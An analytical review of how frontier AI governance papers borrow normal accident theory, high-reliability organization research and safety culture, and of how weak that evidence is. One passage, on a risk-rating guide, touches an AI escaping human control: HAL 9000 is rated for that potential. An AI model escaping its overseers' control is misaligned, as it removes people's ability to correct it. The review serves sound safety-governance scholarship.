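# How frontier AI governance proposals use normal accident theory, high-reliability research and safety culture

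## The three theories and the evidence behind them

Frontier AI governance is the effort to decide how companies and governments should control the most capable AI models. The field is young, and its writers often turn to older hazardous industries for guidance. Researchers have used decades of accident reports from nuclear power, aviation, chemical manufacturing and spaceflight to argue about why complicated technologies fail and whether good management can prevent failure. Three strands of that research recur in AI policy papers, AI companies' published safety frameworks and government guidance.

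The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that some technologies will eventually have an accident whatever precautions their operators take. In the same decade, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was more optimistic. It described high-reliability organizations (HROs), which it believed ran hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Safety culture is a looser idea, developed in the nuclear industry, that an organization's shared priorities, beliefs and habits determine how it treats safety. All three ideas have serious critics in their own fields, and the criticisms still apply when people use the ideas for AI.

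### Normal accident theory

Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He was advising the presidential commission that investigated it, according to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made the situation worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow says the rest could have melted too if somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

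His general argument is that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators. Engineers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way that the designers did not foresee and the operators were not trained for. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. Whether the result is a near miss or an accident depends on how fast the failures spread through the system.

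Two properties determine how exposed a system is to normal accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily follow. It grows when components sit close together or share connections, when the system has feedback loops, and when instruments show the machine's state only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has this property. An assembly line does not, because a fault in the middle has no surprising effect near the end. Perrow calls such systems linear. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads quickly from one part to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, nobody can pause the process, and the only buffers are those the designers included.

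Perrow crossed the two properties to make a grid and placed whole industries in it. A few of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

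A dam can fail catastrophically and nobody may be able to stop it, but engineers will understand what went wrong. A university is full of unplanned interactions and comes to little harm from them, because it can find another dean or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants and their neighbours in the grid combine both properties, and they also pose a dilemma of management. Fast, tightly coupled processes call for central command, since only the top of the organization sees the whole. Puzzling interactions call for authority on the spot, since only the operators can make sense of small failures as they happen. Perrow doubted that one organization could do both, and saw no clear way out short of massive redesign. (For the systems with the worst catastrophic potential he went further and recommended abandoning some of them.)

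Perrow calls an accident that arises from such unforeseen interactions a "system accident." In the pure case, nobody did anything seriously wrong. In a component-failure accident, a part breaks or someone makes a mistake, and the damage follows by a route that people could have understood and blocked. Component-failure accidents are far more common, even in dangerous industries, and Perrow thinks organizations could prevent them. He blames their persistence on production pressure, on investigators who find it convenient to fault the operators, and on arrangements that leave the public to bear the losses.

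The theory therefore covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. Perrow reviewed the famous disasters that followed his book: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and all four were avoidable. He concluded that none was truly a system accident, so citing Chernobyl as an example of a normal accident contradicts his view.

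Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are too ill-defined to settle what it covers, that it applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Sammarco cites Hopkins's complaint that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Without a measure, a theorist can hear about an industry's accidents and then place it in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, where systems are complex and tightly coupled. In a note to the chart, quoted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), Perrow conceded that he had quite possibly inferred the properties of some systems from a rough idea of how often they failed. He said that the scheme needed to be tested on systems outside his own set.

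Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any such test could count against the theory. Even a long record without accidents does not rule out a normal accident tomorrow, and an analyst can redraw the boundary of "the system" to change whether an event counts as one. They still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, society behaves as if it were false. That is a reasonable view of the theory's value as a warning, but it gives no basis for saying how likely an accident is in a particular plant or AI company.

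The closest thing to a proper test of normal accident theory comes from oil refineries. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. According to Sammarco, Wolf modelled each refinery as a network of process units, the pipes that link them and the points where staff monitor and control the flow. From these he calculated an index of complexity, the maximum number of states the plant could be in. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Wolf's follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of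 accidental releases. He suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry.

Wolf showed that, within one industry, the more complex and more tightly coupled plants had more accidents of a certain type. This answers the complaint that nobody can measure complexity at all, although Sammarco points out that the index works only for refineries. But the finding falls short of validating the theory. Most accidental releases could be component failures, which the theory does not claim to explain, and the finding about resources also fits the ordinary view that plants short of money maintain their equipment badly. The refinery data also do not test Perrow's boldest claim, that no precaution could have brought the number of accidents to zero.

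Sammarco tried to do for computer systems what Wolf had done for refineries. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex simulations of a lighting control system. Five of his 15 measures of complexity correlated with people finding the system less predictable, observable and usable. Complexity therefore seems to confuse operators, which is one step in Perrow's explanation of accidents, but the experiment did not measure accidents themselves.

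Perrow himself reported one piece of contrary evidence. At the start of 2000, many computers and embedded chips failed because of how they stored dates, but the failures stayed isolated. He credited the repairs people had made beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, which may be only loosely connected to one another.

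### High-reliability organizations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, the core of the Berkeley group, instead looked for organizations that worked with hazardous systems and seemed to make almost no serious errors, and asked what those organizations did. They studied nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

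The researchers found a strict chain of command on the carriers alongside a good deal of local authority. The lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people, supervised by a senior officer, shared control over the settings of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they had solved it or found somebody who could. This looks like a working answer to the dilemma that Perrow thought insoluble, since the organization was centralized and decentralized at once.

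Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research in 1999 into five attributes, and these are what most later writers mean by HRO principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat anomalies and near misses as warnings, and managers want to hear bad news.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people resist filing an odd event under a familiar and harmless heading. NASA managers did the reverse when they dismissed the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia as one more debris strike among many.
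- Sensitivity to operations: leaders know what is happening where the work gets done.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization expects some failures to get through and prepares to keep running or to recover.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The 1999 article called the last item "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe gave it its better-known name in a later book. *Applying high reliability organisational principles in the resources industry*, published by AusIMM, a professional body for mining, says this principle causes the most confusion. It also notes that Weick and Sutcliffe were stating a theory, not reporting an empirical study of any particular organization, a caveat that few who borrow their work repeat.

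The empirical studies have their own problem with how researchers selected cases. According to Johnston's *What do we really know about HROs*, they picked organizations that had, "in the researchers' view in any case", run nearly free of error for long periods. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that it is hard to think of a hazardous organization that would fail this test. One can imagine a possible disaster for every second of a working day, so even an organization with daily deaths could pass. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a given time, and they note that landing on aircraft carriers has a relatively high accident rate by that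 standard.

The studies also lack a comparison group. Even if every admired organization in the sample is preoccupied with failure, a manager learns little from that unless organizations with bad records are less preoccupied with it, and the Berkeley group did not study a matched set of those. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations. Investigators find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. HRO research has the reverse problem because it describes successful organizations. The five attributes may well be good practice, and the descriptions of carrier decks are rich and careful, but they cannot show how much of the success the attributes caused.

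### The dispute between the two schools

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan collected accidents and near misses from the history of the US nuclear arsenal and asked which theory explained them better. The arsenal was a good test case because high-reliability researchers would expect that kind of organization to succeed. In a passage quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, Sagan describes their assumption that good design and management can compensate for human frailty as plausible rather than a naive faith in rationality.

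Sagan still sided with Perrow. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found that group interests within the nuclear commands had made training ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents, and that some of the lessons they did draw were counterproductive. Sagan also argued that backup systems and safety devices can do more harm than good.

Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader can take Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or of a robust system, and that the near misses alone can't settle which is right. How people behaved after each near miss is better evidence. If organizations under strong pressure to learn often failed to do so, that counts against the Berkeley group's optimism, whether or not one believes accidents are inevitable.

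Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works in system safety, a tradition that treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system. She and her colleagues think that both schools defined complexity and coupling too loosely and classified entire industries when they should have looked at particular designs. On this view, air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct an error in time. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert their aircraft in peacetime, when the researchers visited. The Berkeley cases therefore do not refute Perrow, because they are not the tightly coupled, complex systems he was writing about. Dulac and colleagues add that La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves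 described staff who had nearly full knowledge of their technology, which interactive complexity rules out by definition.

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy. He was right that it adds complexity and encourages overconfidence. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But engineers can also remove the hazard, substitute a harmless material, simplify the design or decouple its parts, and these measures often make a system less complex. The risk of accidents therefore depends on the design people choose and what they give up to get it, so accidents are neither normal nor abnormal for an industry as a whole.

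They also argue, less convincingly, that accident rates do not match Perrow's grid, since aviation is very safe while mining, refineries and chemical plants are not. But Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous corner of the grid, beside nuclear plants. He claimed only that this corner would have system accidents, not that it would have the most accidents of every sort, and he attributed deaths in mining to component failures. This defence works, but the more strictly Perrow's supporters confine the theory to system accidents, the fewer events they can test it on, and the closer it comes to the unfalsifiable position that Silvast and Kelman describe.

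Leveson's group also distinguishes reliability from safety, which HRO writers tend to conflate. A reliable component does what its specification requires. In their account, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated a spurious signal from the landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early, even though the legs and the software both worked as specified. Conversely, an operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe. Dulac and colleagues conclude that if safety is the goal, people should talk about safety culture instead of a culture of reliability.

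### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" came out of the Chernobyl accident. An expert panel on nuclear safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, used it in a 1986 report on the accident and devoted a 1991 report to it. The 1991 report defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants, as an overriding priority, get the attention their significance warrants. Because this definition includes the desired result, any organization that neglects safety issues lacks a safety culture, and investigators who find a poor culture after a disaster have not discovered anything new.

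Later work broke safety culture into parts that an observer can look for. A 2020 IAEA document lists ten traits, including leaders who show their commitment to safety in their decisions, staff who can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and a questioning attitude towards small anomalies. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter by an expert committee that advises the FAA, takes its idea of culture from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein. Schein distinguished visible artifacts, such as who gets promoted, from the values an organization professes and from the assumptions its members share so deeply that they seldom state them. These assumptions are much harder to change than a mission statement.

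Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about safety at their workplace. Researchers often use it as a measure of safety culture, but a survey captures only the surface of the culture at one moment. In 2022 the FAA's aviation safety office used a general questionnaire about organizational culture. Only 30 per cent of its staff responded, and some of them said they could not see how the questions related to their work. The next year the office switched to questions about the ten IAEA traits, and the response rate rose to 37 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets 70 per cent or more in its own surveys. The National Academies regard the scores as the least important part of a survey and mainly value the conversations it starts.

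Safety culture writers also borrow the idea of "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. It means that people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time a departure passes without incident, the next one seems more normal.

Much of the case for safety culture comes from studying disasters after they happen. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), for instance, describes the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture in Japan as an important contributing factor. Such verdicts deserve some caution because hindsight can influence them. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. When they returned after the leak, they called it an accident waiting to happen.

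Surveys that researchers compare with safety records are better evidence, and safety culture has more evidence of this kind than either of the older theories. The strength of that evidence varies by industry. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found a widespread belief that safety culture matters, but empirical support was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus, Stephanie Payne, Mindy Bergman and Winfred Arthur pooled studies of safety climate and workplace injuries. They separated the effect of climate on later injuries from the effect of injuries on later climate. Both correlations were below 0.3 in size, so each accounted for less than 9 per cent of the variation between workplaces. Past injuries predicted the climate score better than the climate score predicted future injuries.

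The main study of safety culture in nuclear power is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). Two of the three worked for the regulator and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, so they had access that outsiders rarely get. They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear plant in the United States, and compared each site's answers with its performance. Sites with better scores tended to perform better, and the correlations were small to moderate. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of that size explains about 6 per cent of the variation between plants.

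Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear industry safety culture*, cite both studies for the claim that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance". A correlation between plants does not establish that. Employees may rate their plant's safety highly because it has had few accidents in recent years, and the meta-analysis suggests that this happens. Money may also drive both, since a company with money to spare can maintain its equipment and treat its staff decently. Among the refineries Wolf studied, those with more resources had fewer releases. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the culture at some sites and see whether safety performance changes. A literature review by PNNL, a US national laboratory, on attempts to change safety culture still calls for more attention to how organizations create and strengthen one.

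### Four questions for the AI documents

Four questions help show how an AI document uses this research. Does it cite Perrow, the Berkeley group or Weick, a later summary, or no source at all? Does it attribute the claim to a theorist or state it as fact? Which policy does it use the claim to support? Does it admit the limits of the evidence, the limits of the analogy, both or neither?

An evidence limit is a weakness in the research behind a theory in its original field, such as few cases or no comparison group. An analogy limit is a reason why a finding from another industry may not carry over to AI. Suppose a policy paper contained this sentence: "Researchers chose the aircraft carriers for their good reputation, and a flight deck is in any case a poor model of an AI laboratory." The first half states an evidence limit, because it gives a reason to doubt the finding even for the navy.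 The second half states an analogy limit, which would remain even if the naval research were flawless. An author who writes only the second half leaves readers to assume that HRO principles have been shown to work in the navy, and that the only open question is whether they will also work for AI.

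## First uses in AI papers and forum posts, 2018 to 2023

Accident research reached AI writing partly through work on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, had written about how semi-autonomous air defences shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he suggested that a military can use autonomous weapons safely only if it is a high-reliability organization. Two academic papers from 2018 draw on Scharre's work, one sharing the Berkeley group's optimism and the other Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable. Neither assesses which school has better evidence.

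### Two papers from 2018

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) begins *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* with the idea that powerful technology magnifies human error. His example is an angry man, who can do far more harm with a machine gun than with his fists. Dietterich asks whether AI will inevitably lead to such catastrophes. He summarizes Perrow's answer in a sentence, then turns to the HRO studies for a more hopeful answer. He concludes that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together function as an HRO.

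Dietterich's summary of Perrow leaves out tight coupling. He says that any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops will have catastrophic accidents, which would apply to universities as much as to reactors. He also presents the five HRO attributes as findings of the Berkeley researchers, although Weick and his co-authors proposed the list as a theory. His only example of HRO practices being applied elsewhere comes from Scharre. The US Navy adopted them on its Aegis cruisers after one of the ships, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. Dietterich does not say whether the cruisers became safer.

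Much of the note is advice to engineers. Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. The systems should combine several different models, so that an error in one does less damage, and track who knows what, so that they can send a problem to the right person. He also wants them to monitor the staff for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations, as even the lowest-ranking sailor did on the carriers.

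Dietterich also says that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales had tried face recognition at 15 public events. The system picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. He thinks the force could still use it reliably if staff checked every alarm and kept the list of warrants accurate. He is more doubtful about a proposal to put face recognition in the body cameras of American police, because an officer confronting somebody believed to be armed has no time to check an alarm. Dietterich finds it difficult to imagine any organization that could solve this problem.

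The body camera example is persuasive but barely needs HRO research, since an officer in a gunfight plainly cannot double-check a computer. The general rule is harder to apply because it requires knowing which organizations are highly reliable, and the answer could range from almost all of them under Roberts's definition to almost none under a strict one. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, wrote on behalf of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. If so, the rule would keep surgical robots, one of Dietterich's own examples of risky AI, out of every American hospital. Dietterich mentions no weakness in the HRO evidence.

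The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, starts from Perrow instead and cites none of the Berkeley group. He argues that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. They are interactively complex because nobody can fully inspect a neural network or test it against every situation it will meet. They are tightly coupled because they act quickly and often connect to other systems, as in high-frequency trading, where a human supervisor may notice an error too late to stop it. Their opacity also makes near misses hard to recognize, so operators may get few warnings before a serious accident. Commercial pressure makes these problems worse, since developers have deadlines and may keep the details of an incident from their competitors.

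Maas allows for exceptions. A court may use a biased algorithm to help with sentencing, but courts act slowly enough for somebody to notice its errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, which makes it easier to share lessons. He worries most about warfare and cyberspace, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to deceive each other's systems. Competing systems there might set off a "flash war" by reacting to each other in ways nobody intended.

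That last case fits Perrow's theory well, because the danger comes from an unforeseen interaction. Many of Maas's other examples fit it badly. Software bugs and biased training data would usually cause what Perrow called component-failure accidents. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered to fool a model, so they are not accidents. Maas also lists the Challenger among the disasters that people have explained with normal accident theory, citing Perrow's 1984 book, but the Challenger was lost in 1986, and Perrow judged that loss avoidable.

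Maas first tells regulators to treat normal accidents in AI as inevitable, but later says only that it "appears plausible" that many AI applications are more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. He calls his policy advice "largely speculative". He suggests that regulators stop relying solely on a human supervisor, who may end up simply taking the blame. He also suggests they look for ways to reduce the coupling or opacity of AI systems, limit their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were built for, and encourage variety in their design so that they do not all fail together. This advice is close to Leveson's view that engineers can design much of the danger out, and is in some tension with Maas's claim that accidents are inevitable.

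Maas and Dietterich disagree most directly about safety devices. Dietterich wants more monitoring and more models running side by side. Maas warns that self-monitoring software and automatic fail-safes add parts that can fail unnoticed, and that people who trust a safety system may take bigger risks. His warning repeats Perrow's objection to redundancy. Who is right probably depends on the device. A separate monitor that can only switch a system off adds little complexity if switching off is safe, but one that feeds its conclusions back into the system's decisions adds much more.

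### Using both theories at once

Critch and Krueger (2020) drew on both schools of accident research in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which sets out 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They refer to the accident research in a passage about how companies and governments might share the oversight of powerful AI. Without a satisfying theory of when such collaboration helps, Critch and Krueger suggest learning from the successes and failures of older technologies.

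They report Perrow's views more accurately than either of the 2018 papers does. They include tight coupling, and they note that he distinguished Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl from normal accidents because serious management failures caused them. This distinction matters for AI policy because writers are most tempted to cite those disasters as proof that dangerous technology will fail whatever anyone does.

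They are less careful about high-reliability organizations. They cite Dietterich and list the organizations that researchers had studied, which by then included electricity providers and a large California fire department. They describe these as institutions with strong track records but do not mention how researchers chose them or that the studies had no comparison group. Their hopes for the research are modest, though, and they write that "perhaps" somebody could one day turn it into quantitative principles for AI systems that serve several people or institutions at once.

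HRO research may not be able to supply such principles. The Berkeley group mostly described how one organization ran one hazardous operation, whereas Critch and Krueger were asking how several institutions could govern a technology together. Perrow's theory is more useful here than they seem to notice. In their list of the pitfalls of collaboration, they warn that institutions which depend on each other may fail together, and that their operations may become entangled and produce unexpected errors. The first danger is tight coupling and the second is interactive complexity, but they don't connect either to Perrow's theory.

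Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, went further and merged the two theories into a practical guide for people deploying AI. They stated as fact both that any system on a large enough scale will have normal accidents, which is a broader claim than Perrow's, and that HROs have an "incredible ability" to avoid major accidents for long periods. To reconcile the two statements, they borrowed a solution from a 2009 article by Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia, who argued that both schools had neglected time.

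On this account, each theory describes a different period in an organization's life. At first the staff are well trained and the procedures match the work, as HRO research describes. Then a good safety record makes people complacent, and they find more efficient ways to work that depart from the written rules. Scott Snook, who studied military accidents, called this "practical drift". It loosens the coupling between parts of the organization, which does no harm on an ordinary day. But an emergency or an unusual mission may suddenly require those parts to work closely together again. The staff are not ready, so they lose track of what is happening, and a normal accident follows.

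Shrivastava and his co-authors also answered Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. They pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes shift over time and eventually line up, at which point an accident happens. But this may take longer than the system's working life, so they concluded that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes".

This account of how organizations decay is coherent and may well be true of some of them, but it fails as a merger of the theories because it drops Perrow's central claim, that a normal accident can happen even at a well-run plant. In the merged version, the accident happens only after a long period of drift, so an organization that resisted drift would avoid it, which is the Berkeley position. Williams and Yampolskiy come close to admitting this when they note that supporters of HRO theory would say the accident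 happened only because the organization had stopped acting like an HRO. That reply also makes HRO theory impossible to refute, since any organization that has a serious accident no longer counts as an HRO.

Normal accident theory and high-reliability research would be more useful for working out how often to expect accidents and what would make them rarer. A safety manager needs to know this, not whether accidents can be eliminated entirely. Design might determine how hard a system is to control, while training and habits determine how well people control it. But this approach requires some estimate of how often accidents happen. Williams and Yampolskiy have none for AI, and without one nobody can say that an inevitable accident is too far off to matter.

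The guide itself asks an analyst to rate an AI system and whatever it controls. Some of the ratings concern whether people could step in: how soon the AI's output takes effect, how visible its workings are, how often anyone checks on it, and how easily an operator could correct it. The risk of a system accident comes from a simplified version of Perrow's grid:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
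|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

The guide's rules depend on the ratings. If operators cannot correct the AI or take it offline, they should maintain a backup that does not use AI. If bystanders or future generations could suffer significant damage, the operator must have an ethics committee. None of the rules covers whether staff report near misses or whether a junior employee can stop the work, so the guide contains very little of the HRO research.

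One of the rules also conflicts with the theory behind it. When the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing complexity around the AI and adding centralized control, to move the system towards the safe corner of the table. But they say earlier that centralization increases coupling as well as reducing complexity, so their remedy would move the system left on the table but also up, towards greater risk. This is Perrow's dilemma of management again. The HRO answer to it combines central and local control, and the rule leaves out the local part.

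The paper tries its guide on a robot vacuum cleaner, on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay gets the top rating for system accidents, the one a nuclear plant would get, even though it failed without any obscure interaction. A second table rates the damage it could do as low. HAL is more revealing because the paper rates it twice. With knowledge of the plot, its potential to escape human control is rated at level 2 out of 3. Based only on what the crew knew beforehand, the rating is level 0, because engineers had said the computer was perfectly safe, so the checklist would have missed the danger for the same reason the crew did. The paper acknowledges that the guide still needs testing on real systems.

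### Arnold's notes and the hospital data

Raymond Arnold, the next writer to take up HROs, was more sceptical. His *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes from 2022 on the forum LessWrong, grew partly out of conversations with Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES. Arnold had spent about ten hours on the subject, working largely from a summary of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe's handbook for managers on how to imitate HROs. He could not tell how well supported its advice was, because it recommends many changes to an organization's culture but "doesn't say 'we tried these interventions and it worked.'"

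None of the four academic papers had raised this limit of the evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) still describes high-reliability organizations as ones that "consistently avoid catastrophe".

Arnold also saw a limit to the analogy. Nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals do roughly the same thing over and over, and mistakes usually become apparent quickly, but AI research has no such regular feedback. He doubted that advice to focus on operations instead of strategy would suit a research company. He also saw a problem with deferring to experts, since the people who are best at designing AI may not be the best at thinking about its dangers. He suspected that the engineers who design new aircraft would be a better comparison than the crews who fly them, but he had not found research on those engineers.

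Arnold then looked for organizations that had tried the interventions and found examples in hospitals. Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, had adopted the principles of high-reliability organizations and reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. These events were departures from the standard of care that reached a patient and did more than minor temporary harm. Arnold at first disbelieved the result, although he thought it would be important if it were true.

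In March 2023 Arnold used the Genesis graph in a longer post, "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard". The plan in the title is to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to stop if the next one looks too dangerous to run. Arnold argued that stopping would be very hard for a company because projects have momentum, staff worry about their jobs, and researchers who disagree with a pause can leave for a competitor. He thought a company would need a high-reliability culture to stop, and on his reading Genesis had needed about eight years to build one. He knew people who expected human-level AI sooner than that, so he urged companies planning to work this way to start changing their culture immediately and make this one of their top three priorities.

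The Genesis result is a self-reported before-and-after comparison in one organization, with no control group. Other things may have changed at Genesis over those nine years, such as equipment, staffing or patient mix, and hospitals elsewhere may have improved too. A hospital group that starts a safety campaign after a bad year will probably see some improvement even if the campaign has no effect.

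The count also depends on whether people report events and how the hospital classifies them. At Genesis, staff submitted reports, and a risk specialist decided whether to ask the chief medical officer for an investigation. Doctors had no formal training in the reporting system and mostly passed their concerns to nurses. Genesis trained other staff to report, which should have raised the count, so under-reporting does not fully explain the fall. But Arnold noticed that "standard of care" is vague, and a hospital can count fewer departures from a standard by interpreting it more generously.

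Zero is also surprisingly low. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* cites a rate of about one serious adverse event per 1,000 hospital admissions, which would mean about 20 a year for a group with 20,000 annual admissions. The definitions differ, since a patient can suffer an adverse event without anyone departing from the standard of care, but a fall to zero still needs more explanation than Arnold found in the Genesis report.

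Other hospital studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a recent scoping review, covers only eight studies. In one of them, hospitals that applied HRO principles had 32 per cent fewer serious safety events and 71 per cent fewer hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections and falls. Both figures are associations, and a drop of about a third would still leave most serious safety events occurring.

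Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, invited 95 children's hospitals and other paediatric organizations to take part and compared the 25 that gave usable results. They found no link between an organization's overall high-reliability score and serious harm to patients. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), where 1 means no link and anything lower means that higher scores went with less harm. The leadership score had no measurable link to harm either. Higher safety culture scores did go with less harm (0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95). With so few organizations and several scores to test, that could be chance, although it agrees with the research on nuclear plants and workplace injuries. The study gives little support to the full HRO programme, since only one part of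 it had a measurable link to harm.

In a later review attached to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Arnold says he assumes the graph is "exaggerated and confused" but still thinks it suggests a lower bound on how long an organization takes to become highly reliable. This reasoning works for Genesis itself, because if the hospitals had improved less than they claimed, the full change would have taken longer than eight or nine years.

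It does not work for other organizations, because a company with 200 employees in one building may be able to change faster than five hospitals, and a new company can choose its habits from the start. If the fall came mainly from the way Genesis classified events, the graph is not evidence of how fast a culture changes. The graph also doesn't show how much of the benefit came in the first two or three years, which an AI company in a hurry would want to know. Arnold's advice to start early is still sensible whether the change takes three years or ten, but his claim that companies have too little time left has much weaker support.

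Readers of the 2023 post proposed other comparisons. One thought that AI companies should learn from firms that design computer chips and self-driving cars, where a separate team, often larger than the design team, only looks for faults. These firms fit Arnold's worry about research better than aircraft carriers do, because they build new technology and must decide when it is ready to release. Another reader passed on his wife's account of a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses. The staff had taken about a month of safety training and passed an exam, yet they put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits when the warning signals came on. The story is second-hand, but it clearly illustrates normalization of deviance among people who knew the danger and faced it themselves.

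Arnold then spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not put more emphasis on high reliability. By his own account, the effort petered out.

### Manheim on safety culture

In his 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim asks whether AI companies can build a safety culture at all. He argues that most other safety measures depend on culture. If people at a company do not care about safety, its risk assessments become box-ticking and it finds ways around regulation, as car makers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards can help companies whose people do care. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could lead to disaster, cites both Manheim's preprint and the Dietterich note.

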